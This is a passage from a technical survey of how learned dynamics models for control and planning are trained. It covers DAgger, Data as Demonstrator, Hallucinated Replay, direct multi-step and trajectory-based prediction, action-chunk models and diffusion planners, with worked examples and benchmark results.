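Part of the benefit of a rollout loss comes from training on predicted inputs, which an engineer can do without backpropagating through a rollout. The engineer runs the model, saves the states it predicts, and adds them to the training set as inputs, with the true next states as targets. Fitting the model is then ordinary one-step regression.

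This relabelling grew out of DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Both methods enlarge the training set in rounds. DAgger takes new measurements from the real system, while relabelling reuses recorded ones.

### DAgger: new data from the current policy

DAgger began in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which the learner acts, the expert states what the learner should have done in each state it reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far.

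*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) adapted the loop to dynamics models. Each round first computes a good policy for the current model. Half the new transitions come from running that policy on the real system, and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights with added noise. The round ends by refitting the model to all the data collected so far.

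Their analysis shows why the policy's own data matter. If a model is fitted once to exploration data, the extra cost of the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ over any comparison policy $\pi'$ is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\tfrac12\,(c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'})\,H\,\epsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the planner's own error, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the one-step error on the training data, and $H$ is a constant that depends on the discount factor and the range of costs. The factor $c_\pi$ is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state and action and how often the data contain them. Suppose a model is badly wrong in a region that makes up 0.1% of the data. This barely raises its training error, but a policy that spends 20% of its time there meets the error 200 times as often. Planners tend to find such regions, because a wrong model can predict low costs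 there.

With DAgger, $c_{\hat\pi}$ drops out of the bound. Half of each round's data comes from the current policy, so no state is more than twice as frequent under that policy as in the round's data. The factor $c_{\pi'}$ remains, because no method is guaranteed to match a good policy whose states it never explored. The guarantee holds even if the class contains no perfect model. If DAgger fails to find a good policy, then no model in the class fits the collected data well.

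Ross and Bagnell tested this on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. One hovering task had a control delay, so no model based only on the current state could be exact. DAgger learned to hover with all three exploration distributions they tried, while fitting the model once worked with only one of them. An earlier method that used expert data only in the first round improved and then levelled off.

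DAgger has to run imperfect policies on the real system, which may break the limits the engineer wants to respect. It also trains the model only on true states, so the model learns nothing about predicted states that the system could never reach.

### Data as Demonstrator

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, kept the rounds but used relabelled measurements instead of new ones. Their method, Data as Demonstrator, uses the recording in place of the expert.

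1. Fit a one-step model to the recorded pairs.
2. Run it from the start of each recorded trajectory, feeding its predictions back in.
3. Pair each predicted state with the recorded state one step later.
4. Add these pairs to the training set, keep all the old ones, and refit.
5. Repeat, then keep whichever round's model has the lowest error on validation trajectories.

Suppose a system keeps 90% of its value at each step, so the recorded values are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, and the current model has a slope of 0.95.

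| Step | True state | Predicted state | Pair added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | none |
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 → 8.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9.025 | 9.025 → 7.29 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 8.574 | none |

The new pairs have slopes of 0.853 and 0.808, both below the true 0.9, because to fit them the model must undo its error as well as predict the next step. Least squares on all five pairs gives 0.872. This model predicts values that are too low, so the next pairs raise the slope, first to 0.889 and then to 0.894. The slope approaches 0.9 as the early pairs become a smaller share of the data.

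Refitting to the three recorded pairs alone would have given 0.9 immediately. Relabelling is useful when one-step training can't find a good model because the model class is too limited or the data are noisy.

The example also shows that the added pair can make the model less accurate on real states. From a real state of 9.5, the system moves to 8.55, but the added pair maps 9.5 to 8.1, and the first refitted model predicts 8.28. If the upper limit at the next step is 8.4, a planner that starts from a real 9.5 will wrongly accept the plan. This conflict arises only when the predicted state is also one the system can occupy. A pendulum position off its circle has no true successor, so a relabelled pair that starts there doesn't conflict with any real transition.

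### The guarantee

Data as Demonstrator needs a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. With such a learner, at least one round eventually produces a model whose loss on its own predicted states is about as low as the best single model's average loss on the states from all rounds. For linear and kernel models with a regularised squared loss, that model's total rollout error grows at most linearly with the horizon, provided the number of rounds also grows roughly with the horizon. The Lipschitz bound for ordinary one-step training allows error to grow exponentially with the horizon.

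*Training Strategies for Time Series* (Venkatraman, 2017) lists several conditions on the theorem. The theorem does not identify which round produces the good model, and error can rise from one round to the next, so the validation step is essential. The proof assumes fresh trajectories in every round, while the algorithm reuses one batch. Even the best model in hindsight may be poor, because relabelled pairs can have nearly the same input but different target outputs. The theorem for linear and kernel models also assumes a convex loss, and this assumption fails for neural networks.

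### Prediction results

On the first slot-car recording, where the standard method had fitted an unstable model, Venkatraman and colleagues reduced the 300-step error from 0.541 to 0.029. The model's largest eigenvalue fell from 1.0122, which multiplies an error by 38 over 300 steps, to 0.9986, which shrinks it by about a third. At 50 steps the error fell only from 0.0125 to 0.0120, so nearly all the improvement came from making the model stable.

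This was also their most favourable case. On a second slot-car recording, the 300-step error fell by 9%, and the original model was more accurate at some shorter horizons. On a simulated cartpole it fell by 26%.

Later tests covered eight benchmarks: three simulated machines and five videos of moving scenes such as a flag or a fire. With a kernel-based model, Data as Demonstrator cut multi-step error by between 3% (a wind farm) and 57% (the cartpole). Random forests have no useful gradients, so a rollout loss could not have trained them. Data as Demonstrator cut their error by between 0.3% (a helicopter) and 76% (waves on a beach) on the five benchmarks where they were tested.

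Venkatraman describes a trade-off in which one-step error rises as multi-step error falls. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because he measured one-step error on the enlarged dataset, which includes the relabelled pairs. These are harder to fit than recorded pairs, so the error could rise even if predictions from true states were as accurate as before.

### Adding control

*Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) combined relabelling with DAgger. The outer loop runs the current policy and collects new trajectories. Each time the model is refitted, an inner loop replays the recorded actions through the model and relabels the resulting rollouts along those trajectories. The paper compared this method with a baseline that used DAgger and ordinary one-step fitting.

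Relabelling helped most on the simulated helicopter, where it greatly lowered control cost. It also helped a wheeled robot that followed a precomputed sequence of commands without correction, a setting where long-range accuracy should matter most. On a cartpole, the improvement was smaller with noise in the motors, and a seven-jointed Baxter arm improved only slightly. The researchers attribute the arm's small gain to its noisy motors, but also note that the task was easy enough for DAgger alone.

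The wheeled robot had three trials and each of the other systems had five. None of the tasks had a constraint, and the reported cost was always that of the best policy found so far, which hides any bad policies tried along the way. Those policies would matter on a machine with safety limits, because they were all run on the real system.

### Hallucinated Replay

The year before Data as Demonstrator, Talvitie's *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* proposed nearly the same training pairs for planning from images. His method, Hallucinated Replay, picks a random recorded step, replaces part of the model's input with a sample from the model, and keeps the true next observation as the target.

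Talvitie's test was a tiny golf game on a grid of 20 by 3 black or white pixels. The player chooses when to hit a ball, which knocks down a wall, bounces back and then has to cross a pit while a sliding cover is over it. The model predicts each pixel from its neighbourhood in the last two images. Perfect prediction needs a neighbourhood nine pixels wide, but he gave the model seven. The neighbourhood of a pixel next to the ball is then too narrow to show whether the ball is about to bounce off the wall, so rollouts sometimes contain a stray black pixel. No real image contains one, so the model's next prediction is unreliable, and within a few steps the picture is meaningless.

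He tried three ways of building the inputs. The first replaced only the latest image with a sample, the second replaced either of the last two, and the third replaced the whole input with images from a longer rollout.

Planning with models trained only on real images did no better than random play. Training with any of the three kinds of hallucinated input led to nearly perfect play, although none of the resulting models was better at one-step prediction and one was much worse. These models still produced the stray pixel, but they had learned to predict that lone black pixels turn white. Replacing one of the last two images worked best. Inputs from longer rollouts worked less well, perhaps because they were mostly noise early in training.

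When Talvitie widened the neighbourhood to nine pixels, so that the model class included a perfect model, Hallucinated Replay learned more slowly than training on real images. Waiting 50 episodes before using it removed almost all of the delay. Relabelling therefore seems to help mainly when the model class is too limited.

### Why accuracy on predicted states matters more

Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explains these results with a chain of error bounds. The quantity of interest is the value error, meaning the average gap between the return that the model predicts and the one the real system gives. Let rewards lie between 0 and $M$, and let rollouts last $T$ steps with discount factor $\gamma$. If the system is deterministic and the action sequence is chosen without looking at the state, then

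$$\text{value error}\;\le\;M\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}m_t\;\le\;2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}h_t\;\le\;\frac{2M}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\gamma^t-\gamma^T)\,o_t.$$

The three error terms are:

- $m_t$, the multi-step error, is the average distance between the true and predicted distributions at step $t$.
- $h_t$, the hallucinated error, is the chance that the model misses the true next state when its input is its own prediction.
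- $o_t$, the one-step error, is the same chance when the input is the true state.

Multi-step error gives the tightest bound but is hard to minimise directly. Hallucinated error comes next, and relabelling trains on it.

The one-step bound is loosest because it assumes the model never recovers from a mistake. Suppose a model misses the next state 10% of the time whether or not its input is correct, so it recovers from most mistakes. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 15 steps, the hallucinated bound is $1.4M$ and the one-step bound is $8.1M$. The largest possible return is $7.9M$, so the one-step bound is uninformative for this model.

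A tighter bound makes hallucinated error a better training target in principle, but does not guarantee that minimising it produces a better plan. Both errors also count a prediction as wrong unless it matches the next state exactly. This suits images made of black and white pixels, but almost every prediction of a joint angle is slightly off, so both errors would be close to 1. The simulation lemma has the same problem.

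### The coin that penalises a perfect model

The ordering fails if the system is random. Talvitie gives the example of a fair coin that is flipped once and then stays as it landed. A perfect model samples its own flip, which differs from the real one half the time. Suppose the model samples tails and the real coin lands heads. The model then correctly predicts that tails will stay tails, but this counts as an error because the recorded next state is heads.

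Training on the relabelled pairs makes this worse, because in them a settled coin appears to turn over half the time. If the training set mixes them equally with recorded pairs, the refitted model will predict that a settled coin turns over 25% of the time. Huszár identified this flaw in scheduled sampling, and it affects any method that compares a random rollout with a single recording.

A deterministic system can have the same problem if the policy depends on the state. Suppose the player sets the coin to heads or tails at random and then leaves it alone. If the player chooses separately in the model and in reality, the two coins again differ half the time. Using the same action sequence in both avoids this, which is why the theorem requires actions that do not depend on the state. Most recorded data come from feedback controllers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, even when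 the recorded actions are replayed.

Sensor noise that is independent at each step is less harmful because it does not affect later states, so resampling it does not contradict them. Feeding back average predictions removes this bias in linear systems, but it does not work for the coin, because the average of heads and tails is not a possible state of the coin.

### Shooter: moving and fixed targets

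Talvitie's Hallucinated DAgger-MC algorithm combines DAgger with relabelling and uses a Monte Carlo (MC) planner. Each round starts from states that the current policy or an exploration distribution visits. The algorithm then runs the same random actions in both the model and the real system, and pairs each of the model's states with the real next state. This requires resetting the real system to chosen states, which is easy in a video game but usually impossible with a physical machine.

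The test was a simple game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point from the score, a hit adds 10 and a bullseye adds 20. In one version the bullseyes slide back and forth. The model receives only the current image, so it can't predict which way the bullseyes will move, but it can predict everything else perfectly.

This small gap made ordinary training fail. Errors around the bullseyes produced images unlike any in the data, and within a few steps the targets disappeared from the rollouts, so a planner using the model would predict no benefit from shooting. Hallucinated DAgger-MC learned a good policy with the same class of model. When the bullseyes stayed still and a perfect model was available, ordinary training with the same planner did better than Hallucinated DAgger-MC, as it had in the golf game.

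### When self-training makes the model worse

Hallucinated DAgger-MC uses a separate model for each step of the rollout. To test whether this was necessary, Talvitie trained a single model for all steps on the version with fixed bullseyes. It did well with short training rollouts, but its performance collapsed as they lengthened, even though the model class contained a perfect model.

The cause is a feedback loop. A deep rollout may produce an image with all three targets missing, while the recorded next image shows them. Training on that pair teaches the model that targets can appear where there were none. Its next rollouts contain new errors of this kind, which become inputs for the following round.

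The loop can diverge quickly, even when the model has only a single slope. Suppose the true slope is again 0.9, but each refit uses only the pair whose input is the third predicted state and discards all earlier data. A model that starts from 10 with a slope of 0.95 predicts 8.57 at the third step. The true next state is 6.56, so the new slope is 0.77. The refitted model's third prediction is 4.48, so the following slope is 1.46, and the one after that is 0.21. When the error in the slope is small, each refit reverses its sign and multiplies its size by about the depth of the rollout, which is three here. Data as Demonstrator damps these swings by keeping the recorded pairs and the data from all earlier rounds.

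Using a separate model for each depth avoids this feedback loop. The model for the third step takes its inputs from the first two models, so changing it cannot change its own training inputs. With clean data in the slope example, the first model learns 0.9, which gives the second correct inputs, and so on. The performance guarantee applies to this version, but a 15-step rollout needs 14 models, and each has to learn the same dynamics from its own share of the data. Training them separately may also miss the best combination, since a slightly worse model at one step could give the later ones better inputs.

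The other remedy is to keep training rollouts short. In the single-model experiment, shorter rollouts always worked better, but there is no theory for choosing their length. Venkatraman also suggests discarding predicted states that have drifted too far from the recording. Both measures remove the pairs that require the largest corrections, which are the most likely to teach the model something false.

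### Rewards and costs in impossible states

A predicted image with half a target missing also needs a reward, but the real system never supplies one. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows that even a reward function that is perfect on every real state can lead to catastrophic plans, because it may assign any value to an impossible state. Talvitie therefore also relabels rewards, training the reward model to map each predicted state to the reward that the real system gave at the same step. A rollout can then predict the return correctly even when its predicted states are wrong. Talvitie proves that the resulting bound is at least as tight as one that adds reward error to hallucinated state error.

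The same argument applies to a learned cost. Suppose the real cart reached 1.09, breaking its limit of 1.00, while the model predicted 0.93. A cost model trained on relabelled data would learn to treat a predicted 0.93 under those actions as a violation. Talvitie tested only rewards, and the theorem still depends on its earlier assumptions, so extending the method to constrained planning is reasonable but lacks direct evidence.

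### Relabelling compared with a rollout loss

A rollout loss passes gradients through the earlier predictions, whereas relabelling treats each predicted input as fixed data.

For the vessel with the noisy thermometer, the difference is small. If the training set always contains equal numbers of recorded pairs and pairs from two-step rollouts, the slope settles at 0.77. A two-step rollout loss gives the same slope when gradients stop at the predicted input, and 0.78 with full gradients.

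The ratio of recorded to relabelled pairs matters more. As published, Data as Demonstrator adds the recorded pairs once but adds a new batch of relabelled pairs in every round, so the recorded pairs gradually lose influence. The vessel's slope then drifts to 0.80, which is exactly right for the second step but gives a prediction of 8.0 after one step, when the best prediction is 7.2. Adding another copy of the recorded pairs in each round prevents this drift.

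Relabelling is better for models that gradients can't pass through, such as random forests, and for linear models that least squares can fit in one calculation. It also avoids exploding gradients, though the collapse in Shooter shows that it can become unstable in another way. For neural networks, a rollout loss is usually more convenient because it generates new predictions at every update, while a stored dataset still contains the mistakes of old models.

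### Current use

By 2019, relabelling was one of several options. *When to Trust Your Model*, a paper from that year on planning with learned models, mentions training a model on its own outputs as an alternative but relies on ensembles of models.

The idea persists most clearly in training losses. Venkatraman calls scheduled sampling, published shortly after Data as Demonstrator, a very similar algorithm. The pushforward trick for fluid models is even closer to Data as Demonstrator, because its extra loss term amounts to training on a relabelled pair that is regenerated at each update.

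Stored sets of relabelled pairs seem to be much less common than rollout losses. The Robotic World Model of 2025 and the adaptive-rollout method that Zymla and colleagues tested in 2026 both compute their predictions within the loss. Two examples can't show what the whole field does, but they are consistent with the practical reasons for preferring a rollout loss with neural networks.

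## Predicting many steps ahead without chaining

Rollout losses and relabelling keep the one-step model and train it on its own errors. A direct multi-step model avoids those errors by predicting a distant state from a true one. For linear systems, it needs more data than a one-step model when the latest observation contains the full state, but has less bias when part of the state is hidden. The model must also account for every action between the two states, and the main designs differ in how they do so.

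### One predictor per horizon

Asadi, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model made of $H$ functions, one for each horizon:

$$\hat x_{t+h}=\hat T_h(x_t,a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1}),\qquad h=1,\dots,H.$$

Each function learns by ordinary regression from recorded states $h$ steps apart and the actions between them.

A model with a separate function for each number of steps can test a fixed list of actions, but many policies choose each action after seeing the latest state. To simulate such a policy, the first function predicts the state after one step, and the policy chooses its second action from that prediction. The second function then predicts the state after two steps from the true starting state and both actions, and so on. The predicted states affect which actions the policy takes, but they are never inputs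 to the dynamics model.

A year later, *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* added a bound on the error in predicted reward. Suppose the reward changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between states, and let $\epsilon_h$ be the average error of an $h$-step prediction from a true state. Over $H$ steps, the error in the predicted total reward is at most

$$K\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}(H-h)\,\epsilon_1\ \text{ for a one-step model and }\ K\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\epsilon_h\ \text{ for the multi-step model.}$$

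With $K=1$, eight steps and an error of 0.01 at every horizon, the bound is 0.28 for the chained one-step model and 0.07 for the multi-step model. But if the multi-step model's error grows in proportion to the horizon, from 0.01 at one step to 0.07 at seven, its bound is also 0.28. The multi-step model has the better guarantee only if its error grows more slowly than this.

The paper argues that predicting many steps directly gives less error than chaining one-step predictions, because the gap between training and test error grows slowly with the horizon for a network with bounded weights. However, the argument assumes that training error is the same at every horizon. If the dynamics stretch distances by a factor of 1.1 per step, the true eight-step map can stretch them by a factor of 2.1, and the same network would probably fit it less well. The one-step bound is too low in such a system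 because it assumes that the dynamics don't amplify errors. The multi-step proof also assumes that the policy acts the same way in predicted states as in true ones, which leaves out the effect of prediction errors on the policy's choices. So the theorem doesn't settle which model is better when the dynamics amplify errors.

The 2018 experiments used three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Over 50 runs, the multi-step model was generally more accurate than the one-step model, except at short horizons on Acrobot. When Asadi and colleagues used the models' rollouts to train a value function, intermediate horizons worked best, because short rollouts added little information about the future and long ones contained too much error.

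They also trained both kinds of model to predict frames of the video game Breakout. The one-step model predicted the first three frames well but soon became inaccurate, and its ten-step predictions misplaced the ball in every test example. The multi-step model placed the paddle correctly and sometimes the ball too. They did not use either model to play the game.

The 2019 paper repeated the control experiments with horizons of up to 8 steps and 100 runs per task. Policies trained with the multi-step model matched or beat those trained with the one-step model on all three tasks. In another test on Lunar Lander, looking ahead with the model improved decisions most in the middle of training. Early on, the model was too inaccurate to help, and by the end the learned value function was good enough without it. The paper shows these returns only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer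 than its size.

Random systems need a further change, because a model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. In a small maze game with a randomly moving ghost, such a model predicts that the ghost stays where it is. The 2019 paper therefore trains several functions for each horizon, one for each kind of outcome, and learns their probabilities. This improved two-step planning in the maze.

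### One network for any horizon

Training $H$ functions takes $H$ times as much computation as training one, although total running time in the 2019 experiments never doubled. *Any-step Dynamics Model Improves Future Predictions for Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a single recurrent network instead. The network takes a starting state and 1 to $m$ actions, processes the actions one at a time, and outputs a mean and standard deviation for the final state and reward.

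To add a state to a rollout, the method picks a random number $k$ from 1 to $m$ and predicts the new state from the state $k$ steps earlier and the $k$ actions taken since. The policy can still choose every action from the latest predicted state. Predictions are still chained, but the chains are shorter. If $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, the state at step 100 depends on a chain of about 33 predictions, compared with 100 for a one-step model.

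The network can predict the same state from up to $m$ earlier ones, and Lin and colleagues use the disagreement between these predictions to measure uncertainty. The usual alternative is an ensemble of separately trained models. Lin and colleagues point out that these models' predictions diverge over long rollouts even where there is plenty of data, so the disagreement can make a familiar region look unfamiliar. Their own measure has a related weakness in random systems, where even perfect predictions from a recent state and an older one will differ because the recent state already reflects disturbances that the older one does not.

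Lin and colleagues report that their method learned from fewer trials than earlier model-based methods on simulated robots. They also report better results than recent methods on D4RL and NeoRL, two benchmarks for learning from recorded data. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) separate the network's recurrent updates from the starting state, aiming for rollouts that last a whole episode.

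*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) lets the planner divide the horizon into jumps of different lengths. One model could cover 20 steps as 10 + 6 + 3 + 1, getting near the goal quickly and then predicting the last few steps in more detail. An ordinary one-step rollout is the case where every jump has length 1, so an engineer can compare different divisions without retraining.

### Blocks of actions

A 100-step plan for a robot arm with seven joints contains 700 action values. The block length determines how many enter the model at once.

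| Actions per block | Calls in sequence | Calls that start from a predicted state | Action values per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 70 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 700 |

Making fewer model calls does not by itself reduce the error. If the dynamics multiply errors by 1.1 per step, an existing error can grow by a factor of 2.6 over ten steps, whether the model covers them in one call or ten. At that growth rate, the error from chaining ten one-step predictions can reach 16 times the one-step error, so predicting in ten-step blocks lowers the worst-case error only if a single ten-step prediction has a smaller error than that.

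Longer action blocks reduced rollout error in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, which introduces MAC. Its dynamics model takes a state and ten actions and predicts the state ten steps later, while a second network predicts the total discounted reward over those steps. MAC calls the dynamics model ten times to produce a 100-step rollout, which it uses to train a value function.

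The policy also chooses actions in blocks. A generative network learns to imitate the blocks of actions in the recorded data. MAC uses it to generate 32 candidate blocks, then picks the one with the highest estimated value. The table compares MAC's scores, out of 100, with the best of four other model-based methods and the best of three model-free ones. Most of the training sets contained 100 million transitions.

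| Simulated task | Other model-based | MAC | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving two cubes | 37 | 100 | 95 |
| Moving eight cubes | 0 | 30 | 19 |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| 4×5 button puzzle | 1 | 99 | 91 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 27 | 36 | 98 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0 | 0 | 82 |

MAC also had the best average in four of five groups of manipulation and puzzle tasks when each dataset had only 1 million transitions. The paper attributes the failure on the humanoid mazes to contact with the ground, which changes the motion too abruptly for the model to predict.

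These results depend on more than the multi-step model. F-MPC, one of the other model-based methods, also predicts over blocks of actions, but it plans with the model instead of using it to train a value function. It scored 0 on the three hardest tasks and no more than 37 on the others. When the researchers replaced MAC's generative policy network with a simple Gaussian one, scores on three standard tasks fell from at least 85 to between 0 and 2. MAC also needed the longer blocks, because it could not solve the eight-cube task at all with blocks of a single action.

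### Using controller settings instead of actions

Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, leave the actions out of the input altogether. A controller with a few fixed settings often produces the whole action sequence, so their trajectory-based model takes the starting state, the number of steps $h$ and those settings $\theta_\pi$:

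$$\hat x_{t+h}=\hat f(x_t,h,\theta_\pi).$$

Five hundred steps of actions on a simulated five-jointed arm amount to 2,500 numbers, but the controller that produces them has only 15 settings. The model doesn't have to simulate the controller's reactions to the state, because the recorded trajectories already contain their effects. It can also predict every horizon in parallel.

Training pairs every state in a trajectory with every later state. A trajectory of 200 states gives 19,900 pairs, compared with 199 for one-step training. The pairs reuse the same measurements, so they don't contain 100 times as much information. Even so, when Lambert and colleagues trained models of the arm on 1 to 20 trajectories of 5 to 100 steps, the trajectory-based model needed fewer and shorter trajectories to predict well.

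The model that predicts without chaining was less accurate than one-step models for predictions less than 25 steps ahead, but at long horizons its mean squared error was up to ten times lower. This held on a cartpole, the arm and a quadrotor, even though the one-step models received the recorded actions. The result for the real quadrotor is weaker evidence, since all 16 test trajectories came from the training set and used the same controller settings.

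Lambert and colleagues also compared predictions of total reward over 100 simulated trajectories. The table shows the mean squared error.

| Model | Cartpole | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, recorded actions | 0.057 | 0.485 |
| One-step, actions recomputed from predicted states | 0.979 | 0.072 |
| Network that predicts only total reward | 0.446 | 0.074 |
| Trajectory-based | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Recomputing the actions raised the one-step model's error 17-fold on the cartpole but cut it almost sevenfold on the arm. The error probably fell on the arm because the arm's controller keeps pulling each joint towards its target angle, which also pulls wrong predictions back towards that angle.

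In control tests, the model found good cartpole settings within two to four trials, faster than Bayesian optimisation, which used no dynamics model. It also beat the one-step model when each was used to plan once from the starting state. Replanning at every step with a one-step model worked best.

The trajectory-based model is harder to use with replanning because each change of settings cuts the trajectory into shorter pieces. Only pairs within a piece can go into the training set, so frequent replanning leaves few long-horizon examples. The approach also assumes every plan comes from the same family of controllers. A model trained on linear balancing controllers can't predict the result of an arbitrary action sequence or a neural network policy.

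### Data recorded under feedback

If a system has four possible actions, there are more than a million different ten-action blocks, and a dataset can contain only a small fraction of them. MAC limits the risk of relying on blocks the data doesn't cover by considering only those that resemble recorded ones. This also rules out good plans that are unlike any in the data.

Even data with a wide range of action sequences can mislead a direct model if a controller reacted to random disturbances while recording them. Consider a cart that moves by the size of each push plus a disturbance:

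$$x_{t+1}=x_t+a_t+w_t.$$

During recording, the controller pushes the cart back towards 0 and adds a random push with the same variance as the disturbance. A large second push therefore often means a disturbance has just moved the cart the other way. A two-step model that receives the starting position and both pushes learns this association, and its best prediction of the final position is $0.5\,(x_0+a_0+a_1)$.

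A planner that fixes both pushes in advance does not react to the disturbance, so the correct average final position is $x_0+a_0+a_1$. From position 0 with pushes of 0 and 1, the model predicts 0.5, but the cart ends at 1 on average. If the limit is 0.8, the cart will probably exceed it even though the model predicts that it won't. A one-step model trained on the same data learns the correct effect of each push, because its input includes the position after the first disturbance.

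The error does not arise if the system is deterministic and the data contain the full state. Otherwise, the engineer can record some blocks of actions that the controller chose in advance, or make the random pushes larger. If the variance of the pushes is nine times that of the disturbance, the model learns 90% of the true effect. Trajectory-based models avoid the error when the researchers choose the controller's settings before each trajectory begins, as Lambert and colleagues did in simulation.

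### Agreement between horizons

In a deterministic system with a fully observed state, predicting eight steps at once should give the same result as predicting three steps and then five:

$$T_{j+k}(x,a_{1:j+k})=T_k\big(T_j(x,a_{1:j}),\,a_{j+1:j+k}\big).$$

A one-step model satisfies this condition automatically, but separately trained predictors may not. If two predicted positions 0.02 seconds apart are each wrong by 0.01 m in opposite directions, the speed calculated from them is wrong by 1 m/s. A planner with a speed limit should therefore predict speed directly.

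A model can reach step eight in $2^{7}=128$ ways by combining direct predictions of different lengths. In a preliminary test on Acrobot, *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* averaged the results of randomly chosen combinations. The average was more accurate than either a single eight-step prediction or eight chained one-step predictions, and it improved with more combinations.

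Another option is to train for agreement, as *World Models as Group Actions* does for successive movements. But this can bring back the bias that direct prediction was meant to remove. For the vessel with the noisy thermometer, the best slopes are 0.72 for one step and 0.65 for two. These don't satisfy the agreement condition, so enforcing it would make at least one prediction worse. It is safer to require agreement only if that doesn't raise held-out error.

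### Limits within a block

A model that predicts only the end of each block can miss a violation in the middle. If a cart reaches 1.04 at step 6 and returns to 0.95 by step 10, even a perfect ten-step prediction won't show that the cart passed its limit of 1.00. A policy that commits to ten actions at a time also can't correct the motion within the block.

An engineer could recover part of the missing information by training a network similar to MAC's reward model. It would predict the total cost over the block for a cost budget, or the highest position for a hard limit. A separate predictor for each horizon gives more detail, because it shows when the cart passes the limit. For a fixed list of 100 actions, this takes 100 calls, as many as a one-step rollout, but each call starts from the true state and they can all run in parallel.

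## Planning with diffusion and sequence models of whole trajectories

A direct multi-step model usually outputs one distant state, and in a random system it tends to output the average of the possible states. A trajectory diffusion model generates all the states in a window of time together, often with the actions, and each run produces one possible trajectory instead of an average. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach to planning, in a system called Diffuser.

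### Learning to remove noise

Diffuser treats a recorded trajectory as a matrix with one column per time step:

$$\tau=\begin{bmatrix}s_0&s_1&\dots&s_T\\a_0&a_1&\dots&a_T\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each training step picks a random noise level $i$ between 1 and $N$ and mixes the clean matrix $\tau^0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape:

$$\tau^i=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon.$$

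The factor $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from almost 1 at the lowest level to almost 0 at the highest. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy matrix and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i)\|^2\big].$$

Suppose one entry is a cart's position, 0.5, with $\bar\alpha_i=0.64$ and a noise value of $-1$. The noisy entry is $0.8\times0.5-0.6=-0.2$. If the network correctly predicts $-1$, subtracting the scaled noise, $-0.6$, and dividing by 0.8 gives back 0.5. The network can't determine the noise from this entry alone, but the neighbouring columns help, because a cart that was near 0.48 just before and near 0.52 just after was probably near 0.5 in between. The network therefore has to learn which states and actions occur together.

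Diffuser generates a trajectory by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many passes, because a single prediction from a very noisy matrix is only a rough guess. Its network uses convolutions over time, so within a pass each timestep's column depends only on nearby columns, and repeated passes spread information further along the trajectory. After training only on straight paths, the model could generate V-shaped paths by joining two straight ones where they cross.

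### One planning cycle in Diffuser

Planning for reward needs a second network, $\mathcal J$, which predicts a trajectory's total reward. One cycle then runs as follows.

1. Observe the current state and fill the whole plan with random noise.
2. Use the denoising network to compute $\mu$, the mean of a slightly cleaner plan.
3. Shift this mean in the direction that raises predicted reward, and draw the next version of the plan: $\tau^{i-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+\alpha\Sigma^i\nabla\mathcal J(\mu),\,\Sigma^i\big)$. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance and $\Sigma^i$ is the covariance at that noise level.
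4. Overwrite the first state in the plan with the observed one, so that the plan starts from the real situation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise level reaches zero, execute the first action, observe the new state and start again.

To reach a goal, the program can also overwrite the last state with the goal at every pass, and the network fills in the rest. Both kinds of steering happen after training, so the same trajectory model can be used for several tasks.

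### How Decision Diffuser differs

Decision Diffuser, which Ajay, Du and colleagues published later in 2022, generates only the states. A separate network, called an inverse dynamics model, then takes two successive states and outputs the action to execute between them. *Diffusion World Model* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from the Decision Diffuser paper that diffusion is less accurate at modelling continuous actions.

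Decision Diffuser also replaces the reward gradient with a requested return $g$ as an input to the denoising network. During training, the program hides this input at random, so the network learns to predict noise with and without it. Generation combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i,\varnothing)+\omega\big[\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i,g)-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i,\varnothing)\big],$$

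where $\varnothing$ marks the hidden input. Setting $\omega$ above 1 exaggerates the effect of the request. This method, called classifier-free guidance, avoids the work of training a separate reward model or value function, which *SkillDiffuser* (2023) describes as especially cumbersome in complex planning problems.

### Planner, world model or data generator

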